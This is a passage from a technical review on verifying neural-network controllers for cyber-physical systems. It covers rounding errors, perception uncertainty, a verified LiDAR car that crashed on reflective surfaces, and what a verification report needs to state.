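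An ordinary controller with moderate weights should have far smaller errors than the networks Szász and colleagues designed to deceive. But its errors still need a proven bound, which must hold for every order in which the hardware may add the numbers. Szász and colleagues point out that fixed-point arithmetic makes this easier because the size of each rounding error is known in advance. According to *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems*, embedded systems often use fixed-point arithmetic, while reachability analysis assumes real numbers. Verifying the rounded network directly need not be harder in theory. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that the problem stays in NP for linear specifications, as it does with exact arithmetic.

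In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) extend VerSAILLE, a method that reuses safety proofs for control envelopes, to account for rounding, sensor and actuator errors. They found that some envelopes with a valid safety proof tolerate no error. One example is a robot that can only move towards a wall. At distance p from the wall, it may choose any speed v ≥ 0 for which p - T·v ≥ 0, where T is the length of a control cycle. This is safe in exact arithmetic, but at the wall the robot must choose a speed of exactly zero, so any positive error causes a collision. Letting the robot reverse solves the problem, whereas braking earlier still allows small errors to carry it to the wall step by step.

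Their method therefore tests the envelope before the network. In every state, the envelope must permit at least one action that stays safe under the worst allowed error. The envelope from the earlier work on adaptive cruise control failed this test because it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum. After correcting the envelope, they verified the network with an acceleration error of up to 1.0, which took 9.3 minutes instead of 2.

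Proving that a controller tolerates some error can also reduce the hardware it needs. The robot with reverse gear was proved safe for speed errors of up to 0.25. A 32-bit implementation of its controller has an error of about 0.000005, so its numbers could be shortened to at most 17 bits, which cut the computing time from 68 to 30 machine cycles. The result holds for distances between 0 and 100, the range for which the code was generated.

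When a network chooses between separate actions, rounding can have a large effect. If "brake" and "accelerate" have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can reverse their order, and no small δ bounds the resulting change in action. The proof must instead show that every action that could score highest after rounding is safe. Teuber and colleagues proved this for a cruise controller with three actions and for two collision-avoidance networks that VerSAILLE had already verified in exact arithmetic. The two collision-avoidance networks passed again, in 27 and 19 minutes instead of 19 and 16, but with uniform precision they needed 42-bit numbers.

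Kresse and colleagues avoid rounding in the controller by building it from Boolean lookup tables, so the circuit they verify is the one that runs. Their guarantee still depends on correct bounds for the plant, which they derived separately for each benchmark.

### Estimated states

Many controllers have to estimate the state from camera images or laser scans. The simplest model treats the estimate as the true value plus an error. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) considers the worst case of this error. The error is difficult to bound because nobody has an equation for everything a camera might see.

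*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) obtains the bound from data using conformal prediction. If 999 errors have been collected and the next one comes from the same source, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. With a probability of at least 99%, it is therefore no larger than the 990th smallest of the collected errors. The method then uses the bound in an ordinary reachability analysis.

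This guarantee covers a single reading. Over 100 readings, the chances of exceeding the bound can add up to 100%. To be 99% sure of all 100, one could allow each reading a failure probability of 0.01%, which requires at least 9,999 recorded errors. For a run that never ends, adding up the risks this way gives no guarantee, however much data one has. The controller can also steer the system into places where the sensor performs worse than it did in the recorded data.

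Another option is to model the scene. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) verifies controllers that take only images as input, but the verification still needs the underlying state and a model of how that state changes. The method therefore suits training in simulation, and according to the paper, real scenes would require further guarantees.

### A verified car that crashed

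In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) compared verification results with real driving. They trained networks to steer a small racing car through hallways using a laser scanner (LiDAR), which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in many directions. The specification required the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls while driving for 7 seconds and making a right-angle turn. Their program verified seven of the twelve controllers that used 21 laser rays.

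They then ran each controller ten times in a real hallway of the same dimensions with most reflective surfaces covered, and ten times with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Two controllers caused 18 of the verified controllers' 23 crashes in the uncovered hallway. Each had 9 safe runs out of 10 with the surfaces covered, but with the surfaces uncovered, one had 2 and the other had none.

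The proofs were correct under their assumption that each ray measures the distance to the wall, but a reflected ray makes it look as if there were no obstacle in that direction. The scanner's range in the model was 5 metres, so the error can be several metres, far more than any disturbance allowance could cover. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the turn, but could not train a controller that was robust to the missing rays.

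The paper describes the verification result as strongly correlated with safe driving when the surfaces were covered. A comparison of the controllers does not support this, because 90% of the unverified controllers' runs were safe under that condition, against 91% for the verified ones. The training algorithm made a bigger difference. In the uncovered hallway, each of the six controllers trained with TD3 had 9 safe runs out of 10, including the one that the program had failed to verify. Results from so few controllers are limited evidence about verification in general, but they do show that a failed proof is weak evidence of danger and that a pass is weak evidence of safety if its sensor model is wrong.

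A follow-up, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), learned a model of the scanner's noise from real scans, added a filter in front of the controller, and verified that the car could make the turn with both. This makes the assumption more realistic, but the proof now depends on how well the learned model matches the scanner's actual noise.

### What a verification report has to state

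Someone who did not carry out the proof needs the following information to judge it.

- The plant's equation and parameters, with a bound on the difference from the real plant and the measurements behind that bound.
- The exact network, including its weights, number format and any processing before or after it, and whether the proof covers the implementation or only the network in exact arithmetic.
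- The starting states, the region that the proof covers, and every restriction on the surroundings, such as an intruder that flies level or a hallway without reflections.
- The full specification, with the labelling and all margins. It should be clear whether it applies in continuous time or only at the samples, and whether it has a time limit.
- The type of control, the sampling period, and the longest delay and largest variation in timing. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) recommends publishing the hardware, the loop rates and histograms of the delays. A histogram shows only the delays that occurred, so the report should also say what happens when a reading is missed.
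- The sensor errors that the proof allows. If their bound is statistical, the report needs its confidence level, the number of readings it covers and the conditions under which the data were collected.
- The total disturbance allowance and how much of it each error uses.
- The programs and their versions, and which steps they proved, which they only sampled and which they left undecided.
- For a pass, the exact set of starting states that passed. A percentage of cells is not enough, because the dangerous states may be in the rest.
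- For a failure, whether a trajectory of the real loop confirms it. If only the finite model fails, the report should say whether the model is accurate in both directions and, if so, for which δ2 and ε.
- All tests on the physical system, including the failed ones, and how the test conditions differed from the assumptions of the proof.
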